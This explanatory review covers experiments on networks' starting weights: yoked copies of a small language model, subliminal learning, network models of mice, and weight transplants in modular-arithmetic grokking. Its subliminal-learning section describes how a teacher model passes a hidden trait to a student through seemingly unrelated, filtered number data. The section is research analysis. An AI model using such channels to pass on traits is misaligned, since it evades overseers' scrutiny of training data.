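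The most sensitive checkpoint came at update 1,500, 2,000 or 3,500, depending on the seed. Step size partly explains this. Across ten checkpoints, it correlated at 0.98 with how far the copies' updates later differed, whereas the sensitivity score designed by Liu and colleagues correlated at 0.64. Copies made late in training may stay similar largely because their weights no longer change much.

Liu and colleagues also disturbed Adam's two moments instead of the weights. On average, this separated the copies' updates about as far as disturbing the weights did. Two copies therefore start out identical only if both their weights and their optimiser states match.

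Hardware rounding can also make identical copies diverge, but it doesn't always. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* describes two training runs of a 163-million-parameter language model with the same seed, on different machines more than a month apart. Their final weights were identical to the last bit.

### Yoked copies of a language model

Schulz used identical copies to study whether control over rewards affects later learning. The design comes from animal experiments. In 1967, Seligman and Maier gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them, by pressing a panel. The other dog was yoked, meaning that its shocks stopped whenever its partner's did. A day later, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping a barrier. The dogs that had controlled the shocks learned as well as dogs that had never received any.

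Experiments in which one animal's behaviour determines what happens to both members of a pair have a bias that testing more pairs can't remove, as Church pointed out in 1964. For example, if one dog can press a panel to end the shocks that both dogs receive, the timing of the shocks fits that dog's behaviour better than its partner's. Identical copies of a network avoid this bias because they don't differ until the treatment begins.

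Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney had already yoked one artificial learner to another in *The difficulty of passive learning in deep reinforcement learning* (2021). As Schulz describes it, an active agent learned a task from its own actions, while a passive agent with the same architecture and loss trained on the data the active one generated. The passive agent failed to learn the task. A 1963 experiment in which one kitten walked around while its movements carried another inspired the study. The two agents can't have been identical copies trained on identical batches, or they would have stayed identical. The study tested the task the agents were learning while yoked, whereas Schulz tested a new task afterwards.

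Schulz's copies came from Qwen3-0.6B, a small public language model, and Schulz trained only 37.7 million weights in its last four layers. The copies played a text game in which they answered A or B twice. Schulz first trained the model to answer B then A, and made pairs of copies from that checkpoint. Each copy then went through 64 updates of eight games each. The copy with control received a reward with probability 0.9 after answering B then A, and with probability 0.1 after anything else. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both lost a small amount of reward for starting with B, to represent the effort of pressing the panel.

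For the test, Schulz kept only the weights. Schulz cleared the optimiser state, rescaled the hidden units and used a new prompt with no text about earlier games. In the notation above, the test compares Y(w_C, d, 0) with Y(w_Y, d, 0), where w_C and w_Y are the weights of the copy with control and of its yoked twin. The first stage of the experiment is meant to make w_C and w_Y differ.

In the test, each copy learned a version of the game with new answer symbols. It did so four times from the same weights, once for each possible pair of answers as the target. Performance P was the expected reward minus the expected cost, which Schulz calculated exactly from the copy's answer probabilities. The gain compares average performance during the test with performance before it:

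gain = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈ + P₁₆ + P₃₂)/6 − P₀

The subscripts count updates. Averaged over the four targets, the copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their twins, with a 95% interval of 2.76 to 5.16. The difference was positive in all eight pairs, which gives p = 0.0078 on a sign-flip test, the lowest value possible with eight pairs. The copies with control improved faster, but both groups reached about the same performance after 16 updates.

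The advantage was largest, at 5.39 points, when the target was the previously rewarded sequence. But it also appeared for the two targets that repeated one answer, neither of which had ever been the rewarded sequence. On those, the copies with control began 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points behind in the probability of giving the target sequence, and after four updates they were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead.

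All eight pairs came from one checkpoint, so Schulz trained eight more starting checkpoints and made three pairs from each. The advantage averaged 3.02 points and was positive for all eight checkpoints. For the reverse of the rewarded sequence, the average advantage was 0.61 points, with an interval that included zero. The average was 3.90 points across four starting checkpoints of a model about three times as large.

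### Benefit, harm and practice

A difference between twins can mean that control helped one or that its absence harmed the other. To separate these, Schulz needed copies with no reward training at all. Every update had also included practice on a second game, the same for all copies, and the reference copies received only that practice. The comparison used one new pair for each of the eight further checkpoints:

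| Comparison | Difference in gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, or faster, so the effect came mostly from the benefit of having control. The dogs showed the opposite pattern, as the yoked dogs did worse than those that had received no shocks.

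Control had also changed what the copies practised. In the first eight pairs, the copies with control answered B then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while the yoked copies did so in 634. Schulz therefore trained further copies to reproduce the answers that the copies with control had given, without the game-by-game rewards. These gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control, so practice alone could account for most of the effect.

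A second experiment removed the difference in practice between the copies by training both copies in each of 16 pairs on the same prewritten answers in the same order. In every update, two of the eight games contained the sequence B then A, and two games earned a reward. For one copy, the rewarded games were always the two with B then A. For its twin, Schulz chose the two rewarded games without regard to the answers. The new test task required three answers in a row, each chosen from three options, and the gain was measured over only the first eight updates.

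The copies whose rewards followed the answers gained 8.67 percentage points more in the probability of a fully correct sequence than the other copies, with an interval of 7.71 to 9.45. They gained more in all 16 pairs. They also started 2.92 points higher. The gain subtracts this head start, but a higher starting probability can still make learning faster. All 16 pairs came from a single starting checkpoint, so the result is also less certain to hold for other checkpoints.

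Even with the answers fixed, the two treatments differ in more than control. Every update pushes the network the same way when rewards follow one sequence, but the pushes largely cancel out when rewards are random. Schulz does not settle whether the advantage requires rewards that follow the answers or only training that consistently pushes in one direction. The first experiment somewhat supports the second possibility, since practice without the game-by-game rewards produced most of the benefit there.

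### Exchanging answers and Jacobians

Schulz next examined whether the advantage in the first experiment came from the copies' answers at the start of the test or from how training changed those answers. A linear stand-in for each network made it possible to separate the two. For a small change Δ in the weights, a network's outputs change by about JΔ. The Jacobian, J, is the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. With plain gradient descent, a training step changes the outputs by approximately

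−η J Jᵀ g,

where η is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The outputs determine g, and J determines how far a step moves them. Adam uses a different step, but a simulation of it can also start from these two ingredients.

In the two-weight networks described earlier, J Jᵀ is the sum w₁² + w₂², which sets the learning speed. It is 1.01 in the unbalanced network and 0.2 in the balanced one. A stand-in that keeps these values fixed predicts outputs of 0.41 and 0.17 after four updates, while the real networks reach 0.44 and 0.19. Because the starting outputs are equal, exchanging the Jacobians exchanges the predictions, so the whole difference in speed comes from the Jacobians.

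For the language-model twins, Schulz simulated all 32 test updates and saved the forecasts before training the copies on the test. Over the first eight updates, the stand-in's average error was 0.51 points. Across the four targets, the predicted advantages ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points and the observed advantages from 3.27 to 5.39. When both twins kept their own starting answers but received the Jacobian of the checkpoint they came from, the predicted advantage nearly vanished, ranging from −1.44 to 0.38 points. Swapping the twins' Jacobians reversed the predicted advantage.

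The exchange shows that the advantage lies in how a training step changes the answers, which a test of the answers themselves would have missed. But the Jacobian depends on all the weights, so the exchange doesn't identify which of them matter. It also paired one twin's answers with the other's Jacobian only in the simulation, not in a real network. Transplanting single layers between the twins would be a test on real networks. Identical copies suit this test because their hidden units should still be in the same order after a short separation.

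### Shared starting weights as the variable

Other experiments study what one network can pass to another by varying whether the two share their starting weights. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student network picks up a trait from a teacher through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the experimenter tells the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of numbers. The experimenter then discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers, fine-tunes the student on the rest and asks for its favourite animal.

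The effect can be large when teacher and student start as the same model. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats named the cat in 91.1% of replies, compared with 2.9% for students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that Cloud and colleagues also tried teachers and students with independent starting weights and got negative results. Li and colleagues ran the same control on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained only on the digits, and the student trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. A student that shared the teacher's starting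 weights classified 75.16% of real digits correctly, although it had never seen a digit or a label. A student with different starting weights scored 9.52%, about the same as guessing.

Their explanation uses the Jacobian again. Suppose that both networks have the same weights, and let J_z and J_h be the Jacobians of the digit outputs for a real digit and of the extra outputs for a noise image. One training step on the digit changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T = −η_T J_zᵀ g, where η_T is the teacher's step size. This shifts the teacher's extra outputs by J_h Δ_T. A student step towards the shifted outputs is Δ_S = η J_hᵀ J_h Δ_T, and it changes the student's digit outputs by

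J_z Δ_S = −η η_T M Mᵀ g, with M = J_z J_hᵀ.

The change in the student's loss on the digit is −η η_T ‖Mᵀg‖², which can't be positive. To a first approximation, copying the meaningless outputs therefore never makes the student worse at the digit, and usually makes it better. With different starting weights, the two halves of the calculation contain different Jacobians and no longer form a square. Most of the gap between the teacher's and student's extra outputs would also come from the two random draws of starting weights, not from anything the teacher learned.

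This argument covers one step on one example. Over many steps other terms appear, which Li and colleagues treat as noise that averages out. Their measurements fit that account. The student's updates pointed weakly but consistently towards better digit classification when the starting weights were shared, and showed almost no such tendency when they were not.

The failure with different starting weights also has a simpler cause. Nothing in the student's training indicates which of its ten outputs stands for which digit. A student with the teacher's starting weights has the same initial connections to those outputs, but a student with different starting weights could learn useful features and still score at chance. Pretrained language models don't have this problem, because the word "cat" means the same in all of them. The digit experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether language models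 need shared starting weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tests that directly with 160-million-parameter Pythia models. The study used newly trained models for the comparisons that required different starting weights with the same data order. It counted how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student, whose training numbers came from an unbiased model:

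| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the bottom row, with 5,010 such students, is far above chance, since randomly relabelling the groups rarely gave more than 586. Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but in these models they made it stronger. They gave no such advantage in a set of larger OLMo models, where the median gain was 2.1 points when teacher and student shared only their starting weights, 3.4 when they shared only their training text and 2.5 when they shared neither.

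These results count against a strict reading of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats the teacher as essentially a random network and concludes that the student must share its starting weights. The paper's argument allows an exception when training on similar data produces the relevant structures in both networks, and that may be the case here. In Pythia, artificial number lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. Separately trained models could plausibly learn some of the same associations with number frequencies from similar text.

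A failed transfer is hard to interpret because the effect depends on details of the fine-tuning. Most of these studies use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights, but transfer occurred in the Pythia study even when all the weights were trainable. Transfer in Qwen also depended on the prompt. One group of students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies under the prompt used in training and in 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. A test with different starting weights therefore needs to be compared with a same-start test that succeeded under the same settings.

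The Pythia study also paired teachers and students from thirteen checkpoints of the same run, and an exact match didn't always transfer a preference most strongly. Teachers made from the checkpoint at update 85,000 passed a stronger preference to later checkpoints than to copies of their own. Multiplying a score for the teacher's checkpoint by a score for the student's, with a correction for how close the two were, reproduced 95% to 98% of the variation in grids of such pairings. The transfer depended on how readily the student's checkpoint learned from the numbers as well as how closely it matched the teacher's.

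## Starting weights in network models of learning mice

Neuroscientists can build a network that learns as mice do, change its starting weights and see which changes alter the course of learning. Liebana and colleagues did this for mice whose early bias toward one side predicted their later strategy. In one of their changes, they transplanted weights from trained networks.

### How the mice learned

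On most trials, a grating (a striped patch) appeared on the left or right of a screen. The mouse turned a wheel with its forepaws to move the grating, and earned a drop of water for bringing it to the centre. On some trials the screen stayed blank, and each choice had a 50% chance of earning water. The mice faced the full task from the first day. Of 40 mice, 30 reached at least 70% accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. The other ten had not learned the task after more than 4,300 trials.

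Liebana and colleagues described each mouse with two measures. The bias is the share of blank trials on which the mouse chooses right, minus 0.5. The slope for one side is how much a grating on that side changes the share of rightward choices, compared with a blank screen. Suppose a mouse chooses right on 10% of blank trials, 90% of trials with a right grating and 8% of trials with a left one. Its bias is −0.40, its right slope is 0.80 and its left slope is 0.02, so it relies on the right grating and ignores the left one.

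In the first days, the mice ignored the gratings, but many favoured one side, and this bias usually grew. Later, some mice used both gratings about equally, while others relied mainly on one. The bias on days 4 to 8 predicted which grating a mouse would rely on more in the final five days. Mice with an early bias to one side developed a larger slope for that side.

In the more one-sided mice, the bias also reversed. A mouse that had favoured the right ended up going right when it saw the right grating and left otherwise. This strategy works as well as using both gratings, because each trial shows at most one.

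The early bias seems to have come partly from chance. Liebana and colleagues compared several models of the first five days, and the best one combined an innate preference for one side with chance differences in how often each choice had been rewarded. They found no sign in pupil movements or licking that the mice initially saw one side better than the other.

### The model and its three errors

The model is a linear network with two layers of weights:

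y = W2·W1·x

The input x has three entries: a constant 1; x_L, which is 1 when the left grating is present; and x_R, which is 1 when the right grating is present. The constant represents everything that stays the same from trial to trial, such as the sound that signals when the wheel can move the grating. The two outputs, Q_L and Q_R, are the rewards the network predicts for going left and right.

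W1 has one weight for each input, written a_0, a_L and a_R, and no connections between inputs. W2 connects each input's hidden unit to both outputs. The prediction for choice j is therefore

Q_j = b_j0·a_0 + b_jL·a_L·x_L + b_jR·a_R·x_R,

where the b's are the weights in W2. No weight can be negative. The network turns its predictions into a choice with a softmax rule:

P(right) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q_R − Q_L)))

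With β = 9, the fitted average, a difference of 0.1 between the predictions makes the network go right 71% of the time.

After each choice, the network compares the reward r, which is 1 or 0, with three different predictions. Q_j uses all the inputs, Q_j^stim only the gratings and Q_j^const only the constant. Each resulting prediction error trains a different group of weights, with learning rate α:

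| Weights | Change after choice j |
|---|---|
| W1 | a_i changes by α·x_i·b_ji·(r − Q_j) |
| Grating weights in W2 | b_ji changes by α·x_i·a_i·(r − Q_j^stim) |
| Constant weights in W2 | b_j0 changes by α·a_0·(r − Q_j^const) |

The separate errors are based on recordings of dopamine, a chemical signal involved in learning from reward, in the outer part of the dorsal striatum. In mice that relied on one grating, dopamine rose when that grating appeared. It did not rise when the same mice used the grating's absence to choose correctly, even on days when both kinds of choice were equally accurate. Triggering dopamine release after wrong choices changed later behaviour only for the grating that the mouse relied on, while giving water after wrong choices changed behaviour on every kind of trial.

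A version of the model with one shared error also learned like the mice, but it did not reproduce the different effects of dopamine and water. The three-error version reproduced them only after Liebana and colleagues multiplied its learning rate by 1,000 on wrong choices that triggered dopamine and by 5 on wrong choices that earned water.

They fitted the average starting weights by matching the model's learning curves and simulated dopamine to those of three groups of mice: left-relying, right-relying and balanced. Individual runs then started from random values around these averages:

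| Weight | Average starting value |
|---|---|
| Constant input in W1 (a_0) | 1 |
| Each grating in W1 (a_L and a_R) | 0.05 |
| Constant to each choice in W2 | 0 |
| Each grating to each choice in W2 | 0.2 |

These starting weights depend on the version of the model and are not measurements of a mouse's brain. The single-error version fitted best when the grating weights in W2 started at 0.7 instead of 0.2. Liebana and colleagues also set the spread of the starting weights by hand to make the runs about as diverse as the mice, which means the diversity of the runs is partly built in.

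A shallow version of the network, in which W1 never changes, provides stronger evidence. All of its runs resembled the balanced mice, and their accuracy lacked the long initial plateau near 50%. In this model, one-sided strategies depend on training both layers.

### How a small bias selects a grating

The starting values explain why the network develops a bias before it uses the gratings. In the earlier two-weight example, the speed of learning was the sum of the squared weights along a path. Here that sum is 1² + 0² = 1 for the constant input and 0.05² + 0.2² = 0.0425 for each grating. With equal errors, the network learns about 24 times faster from the constant input, so it learns how often each choice is rewarded long before it learns what the gratings mean.

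A small lead for one choice then tends to grow. Suppose the network predicts 0.06 for going right and 0.04 for going left, which makes it go right 54.5% of the time. While it ignores the gratings, each choice pays half the time. The expected growth of each prediction is proportional to how often the network makes that choice, multiplied by the average error:

- Right: 0.545 × (0.50 − 0.06) = 0.240
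- Left: 0.455 × (0.50 − 0.04) = 0.209

The prediction for going right grows faster, so the network goes right even more often. If W1 stays fixed and the gratings have no effect, a very small gap between the two predictions grows about sevenfold over roughly 1,200 trials, then shrinks as both approach 0.5.

In the simulated runs, the initial gap is mostly due to chance. The two constant weights in W2 typically start about 0.0001 apart, while a single rewarded choice adds about 0.0026 to one of them. So the side a run comes to favour depends mainly on chance events during training (d in the notation Y(w, d, s)) and hardly at all on its starting weights (w).

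Liebana and colleagues isolated the effect of a starting difference by averaging the learning equations over all kinds of trial and choice, which removes random variation. They started the constant's weight to the right choice slightly above, slightly below or equal to its weight to the left choice. These starts produced the right-relying, left-relying and balanced courses of learning. In the averaged model, a small initial imbalance in the constant weights of W2 is enough to determine which grating the network later relies on.

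Under the update rules, a bias turns into reliance on a grating. Suppose a network nearly always goes right and predicts a reward of 0.5 for doing so. The total error is +0.5 when the right grating appears, because going right is rewarded, and −0.5 when the left grating appears, because it isn't. With a grating weight of 0.2 in W2, each right grating raises a_R by 0.0026 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.00026, and each left grating lowers a_L by the same amount. After about 190 trials of each kind, a_R would have doubled from 0.05 and a_L would be close to zero. The network also rarely goes left, so it has few chances to learn that going left is rewarded when the left grating appears.

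Weights close to zero keep learning slow because of saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the average update is zero but small displacements grow in some directions and shrink in others. The two-weight network has a saddle point at (0, 0), where both gradients are zero because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Both weights pass 0.5 after 19 updates when they start at (0.1, 0.1), but they need more than 40 when they start closer to the saddle point, at (0.01, 0.01).

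Liebana and colleagues found a series of saddle points in their model. A run with an early right bias passes close to these:

| Point | What the network has learned | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, as all weights are zero | Has no preference |
| 1R | The constant predicts reward for going right | Mostly goes right |
| 2R | The right grating also predicts reward for going right | Still mostly goes right |
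| 3R | The right grating predicts reward for going right, and the constant for going left | Goes right for the right grating and otherwise left |

The bias reverses between 2R and 3R. Once both the constant and the right grating predict reward for going right, their summed prediction is too high on trials with that grating. The resulting negative errors weaken the constant's link to the right choice. The network then goes left more often when the right grating is absent and is rewarded for doing so, which links the constant to the left choice.

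With enough training, runs leave 3R for the point where the average error is lowest. Balanced runs reach the same point more directly. Learning slows near every saddle point, so a run can seem to have settled on a strategy it would eventually leave. Simulated runs that failed to learn stayed near the first or second saddle point on their side. Their behaviour resembled that of the ten mice that developed a bias but never used the gratings.

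### The transplant

Liebana and colleagues then started W1 from the weights of trained one-sided runs. The new networks did not learn like the mice, because the difference between their late slopes no longer depended on the side of their early bias.

The main text and methods give neither the number of runs behind this result nor a statistical test, so readers can't tell how strong a link could have gone undetected. They also don't report which grating the new networks came to rely on, which affects what the result means. The transplant transferred the donor's strategy if the networks relied on the donor's grating regardless of their own early bias, but not if they all became balanced.

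The structure of the model makes the first outcome plausible. W1 can encode how strongly the network responds to each grating. In a run that relies on the right grating, a_R should be much larger than a_L. W1 can't encode a preference for going left or right, because a_0 multiplies the constant's link to both choices.

Such a difference can have a large effect on learning. Suppose, for illustration, that the transplant raises a_R from its usual 0.05 to 0.8. After a rewarded right choice with an error of 1, the right grating's weight in W2 would then grow by 0.0026 × 0.8 = 0.00208 instead of 0.00013, or 16 times as much. The speed of learning along the whole path would also rise 16-fold, from 0.0425 to 0.68.

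At that speed, the network learns the constant input only about 1.5 times as fast as the right grating, instead of the usual 24 times. It could therefore start using the right grating before an early bias had time to select a grating. A network that happened to lean left would still learn the right grating first, because a_L started low.

The result is evidence against one explanation of the mice's behaviour, that their visual systems responded much more strongly to one side before training and this alone produced the whole course of learning. In the model, starting with such an imbalance removes the link between early bias and late slopes that the mice showed. W1 still matters in the model, because changing it altered the outcome, and the shallow network shows that one-sided strategies don't develop unless W1 can learn.

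The transplant also doesn't test whether early weights cause later behaviour, because the implanted values came from the end of training. By then, W1 contains the results of the strategy as well as anything that led to it. Its values also depend on when the donor's training stopped. With long training, W1 shrinks and W2 grows while their product stays the same. In *Dopamine as a teaching signal*, a commentary on the study, this shift corresponds to the change from goal-directed to habitual behaviour. Transplanting only W1 leaves out whatever has already moved to W2.

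A more direct test would use donors from about trial 1,000, when their bias is near its peak but they hardly use the gratings. One group of new networks would receive only the donor's constant weights in W2, and another only its W1. If the early bias is the cause, the first group should come to rely on the same grating as the donor, even with fresh values in W1. If it doesn't, the bias could still be the cause, because the copied weights might have this effect only in combination with weights that were not copied.

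### Connections between the two gratings

In another variant, each grating could activate both hidden units in the visual part of the network. For example, the left grating might activate its own unit at 0.05 and the other at 0.04, and the right grating might do the reverse. The two gratings would then be harder for the network to distinguish, because they would differ by only 0.01 at each hidden unit, compared with 0.05 when there are no cross-connections.

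Changing the starting strength of these cross-connections produced a range of learning courses, and stronger connections made them more one-sided. But the networks did not fully reproduce the reversal of bias, or the link between early bias and late slopes. A one-sided strategy at the end of training can therefore arise from more than one kind of starting weights. An experimenter who compared only final strategies might have accepted the cross-connections as the explanation, but the order of events during learning was evidence against it.

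The model's success also depends on its wiring. When every input, including the constant, was connected to every hidden unit, the model could not reproduce the mice's behaviour. When cross-connections between the gratings and negative weights were both allowed, it developed only balanced strategies. A larger network that received the screen as pixels produced a similar diversity of learning courses, so the result is not confined to networks with three inputs.

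### Tripling the reward inputs

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, changed the starting weights of a different network model of mice and compared each altered network with an unaltered copy. Nine mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended, whatever they had done. Across 800 trials, the mice learned to collect the water sooner, partly by reacting faster and partly by licking before it arrived.

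Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials tended to be slower to collect it in trials 700 to 800. The correlation was 0.81 (p = 0.008), although with nine mice the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. If a larger dopamine response simply meant more learning, one would expect these mice to be faster.

The model had two parts: a network of 50 interconnected units, which could learn to start licking before the water arrived, and a direct path that produced quick reactions to the water. A dopamine-like signal set the size of each weight update but not its direction. Untrained mice did not lick in anticipation, so Coddington and colleagues searched through random starting weights for networks whose output stayed near zero throughout a trial. They then trained these networks both with their original starting weights and with the weights from the reward input to the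 internal units tripled.

Across six runs of each kind, a larger initial dopamine-like response was correlated with slower water collection at the end (r = 0.73, p = 0.007). The networks with tripled weights developed less anticipatory licking. Coddington and colleagues concluded that a strong reaction to the water itself can interfere with learning to prepare for it.

Within the model, this is good evidence of causation, because the two versions of each network differed at the start only in the tripled weights. The reported correlation pools all twelve runs as if they were unrelated, but comparing the two versions of each network would measure the effect of tripling directly. For the mice, the simulations show only that differences in initial sensitivity to reward could produce the observed correlation.

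Tripling the weights changed both the network's reaction to water and its dopamine-like signal, so this test can't show which change slowed learning. Coddington and colleagues changed dopamine alone in other mice by using light to roughly double the dopamine response to water. They did this in five mice only on trials when the mouse had already licked, and in six only on trials when it had not. The first group ended up licking less in anticipation than the second.

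The model predicts this difference. Trials with early licking tend to turn out slightly worse than expected and other trials slightly better, so amplifying the updates on one kind of trial has the opposite effect on behaviour from amplifying them on the other. A larger dopamine response can therefore help or hinder learning, depending on the kind of trial.

### Dopamine responses before any reward

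In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) looked for differences that existed between mice before training. They used a similar wheel task and also found that early bias predicted which grating a mouse later relied on. The link was fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.417 across 22 mice. Their p-value of 0.0007 comes from a regression that gives outliers less weight, whereas an ordinary correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.05.

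Before training, 18 of the mice watched the gratings with the wheel locked and no water available. Dopamine fibres in the inner part of the dorsal striatum already responded to gratings on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. Mice with stronger responses later relied more on gratings on that side. The responses did not predict how much the mice used gratings on the other side, or their general bias towards one choice.

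Liebana and colleagues recorded from the same region and saw no responses to gratings in the first days. Their gratings had at most 50% contrast, compared with 100% for Pan-Vazquez and colleagues, and they suggested that these may not have been noticeable enough at first. The two studies also took different measurements, one of dopamine release and the other of calcium activity in the fibres that release it.

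In the model, a visual response before training would correspond to a difference between the gratings' starting weights, separate from any imbalance in the constant weights. Liebana and colleagues gave both gratings the same starting weights apart from tiny random differences, so their simulations of the mice leave this possibility out. Both kinds of difference could affect real mice. That would fit the modest correlation between early bias and later reliance on a grating, since bias would be only one of the influences.

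Pan-Vazquez and colleagues also tested whether dopamine at the moment a grating appears can affect performance. In six mice, they used light to activate the dopamine fibres on one side of the brain whenever a grating appeared on the opposite side. Compared with seven control mice, these mice became more accurate on those gratings relative to gratings on the other side.

Either better use of the grating or a growing preference for choosing that side would produce this result. Liebana and colleagues observed such a preference when they stimulated dopamine in the same region at the moment gratings appeared. The stimulation also continued throughout training, so it doesn't show what effect a difference present only at the start would have.

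## Moving weights between networks that learn modular arithmetic

The transplant in the mouse model did not show which strategy the new networks inherited. Networks that learn modular arithmetic avoid this problem because the task has many equally good solutions, and an experimenter can tell from a network's weights which one it learned.

### One task, many solutions

Modular addition takes two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and gives the remainder after dividing their sum by p. With p = 12, 9 + 5 is 2, as on a clock. The networks receive a and b as separate symbols and output a score for each possible answer. Nothing in the input shows that the symbols stand for numbers or have an order.

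One way to solve the task is to turn numbers into angles. Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, write this mapping as ρ(x) = exp(2πikx/p), which places the number x at the angle 2πkx/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the angle goes round the circle as x runs through all p numbers. Park and colleagues note that any k sharing no factor with p works as well as k = 1. If p is prime, this leaves (p − 1)/2 different frequencies (29 for p = 59), because k and p − k differ only in the direction of rotation.

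Trained networks usually combine several frequencies. In the account of earlier work given in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the score of a candidate answer c is the sum, over the frequencies in use, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With p = 59 and the single frequency k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their order. With frequencies 1 and 8, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.68. Frequencies 2 and 16 give the same margin, because doubling both frequencies only changes which wrong answers get which scores. The task therefore doesn't favour either pair of frequencies.

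### Grokking and the competition between frequencies

Modular addition is also the standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but stays near chance on other sums for thousands of updates, then quickly improves to get nearly all of them right. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network on three quarters of the 529 sums modulo 23 and divided its training into three stages. In the first, the network memorised the training sums while many frequencies grew in each hidden unit. In the second, the strongest frequency in each unit kept growing and weight decay removed the others, which made the test loss fall sharply. In the third, from about update 10,000, weight decay dominated and test accuracy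 rose slowly towards 100%.

Their theory also explains how a hidden unit comes to have one frequency. Random starting weights contain every frequency at some strength. Suppose that a unit's weight from the number x includes the wave α·cos(ωx + φ), where ω = 2πk/p, and that its weight to the answer c includes β·cos(ωc + ψ). If the unit squares its total input, its effect on the score of c includes the term

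½α²β·cos(ω(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ).

This term peaks at the right answer only if ψ = 2φ, so 2φ − ψ measures how far the two waves are misaligned. Training reduces the misalignment and enlarges the waves, and better-aligned waves grow faster.

Growth also speeds up as a wave gets larger, which turns a small lead into a large one. For example, if a wave of size x grows at the rate x², then by time 90 a wave that started at 0.011 has reached 1.1, while one that started at 0.010 has reached only 0.1. He and colleagues prove that, with small random starting weights, the frequency with the best combination of size and alignment comes to dominate the unit.

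The starting weights in these experiments therefore determined which frequency each hidden unit learned, but not which frequencies the network as a whole used. The network had 512 hidden units for 11 frequencies, and every frequency ended up in some of them. The transformers in the transplant studies typically use fewer frequencies, and the set differs between runs. Experiments that strengthen a single frequency in the starting weights test the link between starting weights and learned frequencies more directly.

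Frequencies can be present in a network's weights long before it generalises. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) used a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to find the frequency and phase of each unit's weights. Some networks trained on partly wrong labels had an accuracy of 0.40%. When Swaroop replaced their weights with clean waves of the same frequencies and phases, accuracy rose to 95.8%. The same replacement gave substantial accuracy at checkpoints from before grokking. A checkpoint can thus contain most of a solution while the network still fails the test, so an experimenter who transplants weights from an "early" checkpoint may be transplanting frequencies that were set earlier in training.

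### Transplanting an embedding for speed

*Let Me Grok for You* examines how the embedding affects the delay before generalisation. The networks learned addition modulo 113 from a quarter of all sums. They generalised after a clear delay when the embedding was an arbitrary label for each number or came from OpenAI's general-purpose text embeddings. They fitted the training sums and generalised at the same time when the embedding was made from cosines and sines at seven fixed frequencies.

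In the main experiment with GrokTransfer, the embedding transplant described earlier, the donor had four numbers per symbol in its embedding and 16 units in its hidden layer, compared with 128 and 512 in the recipient. Because the sizes differ, the recipient's embedding starts as a product,

E = A·B,

where A is the donor's table of 113 rows and 4 columns, and B is a random matrix with 4 rows and 128 columns. All the recipient's other weights start at random.

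Recipients with a transplanted embedding improved steadily on the test sums, rather than suddenly after a delay. The method also worked when the recipient was an eight-layer transformer and the donor had reached a test accuracy of only 30%. Training both networks took 74 seconds of computing time, compared with 393 seconds for training the transformer from scratch. A two-layer transformer with a transplanted embedding reached 95% accuracy on the test sums 46 epochs (passes through the training data) after reaching it on the training sums. With GrokFast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying part of the gradient, the gap was 1,119 epochs.

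The researchers took embeddings from eight points in one donor's training, between epochs 100 and 2,000, and trained a recipient from each. Recipients did better when the donor was doing better on the test sums, and only embeddings taken after it had grokked gave nearly perfect accuracy with little delay. Every recipient had an embedding of the same form A·B, so that form alone can't explain the gain.

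In the main addition experiment, the gap between the recipient and the network trained from scratch doesn't measure the effect of the transplant alone, because the two differed in step size as well as starting weights. The researchers searched for the best settings separately for each method, which is a fair way to find out which is faster, but this gave the recipient a step size of 0.001 and the network trained from scratch a step size of 0.1.

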